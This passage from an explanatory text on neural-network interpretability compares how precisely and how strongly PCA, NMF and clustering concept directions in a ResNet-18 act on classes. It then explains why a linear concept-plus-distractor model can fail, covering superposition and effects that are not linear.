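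Directions that match concepts well don't necessarily have the most influence. Doumanoglou and colleagues moved activations along each direction and scored how consistently this affected each class, from −1 to 1. With 448 directions in a ResNet-18, the score's average magnitude was 0.73 for PCA, 0.69 for NMF and about 0.6 for clustering. Yet the PCA directions were by far the least precise concept detectors of the three. They may affect so many classes because the activations vary a lot along them.

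### When the two-direction model fails

The model assumes that concepts and distractors add linearly. If a dog raised a channel by 1 on grass and by 3 indoors, there would be no single s, and the covariance formula would return some average of the two effects.

It also assumes that a suitable w exists. w can read one concept exactly only if it is at right angles to every other concept's encoding direction and to every distractor. In the earlier example of superposition, A lay along (1, 0), B along (0, 1) and C halfway between them. Only the zero vector is at right angles to both B and C, so no linear detector can read A without interference. The same problem arises in any layer where the other signals span the whole space. z is then only approximate, and its errors carry over into ŝ.

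Even with the correct s, the effect of a small change may not predict the effect of a large one. Suppose a class score depends on the amount of a concept α as α − 3 · max(0, α − 4). At α = 3, the derivative is 1, so the concept appears to support the class. But raising α from 3 to 6 lowers the score from 3 to 0. For a large change, it is safer to make the change and measure the result, as long as the network could produce the new activations from a real image.
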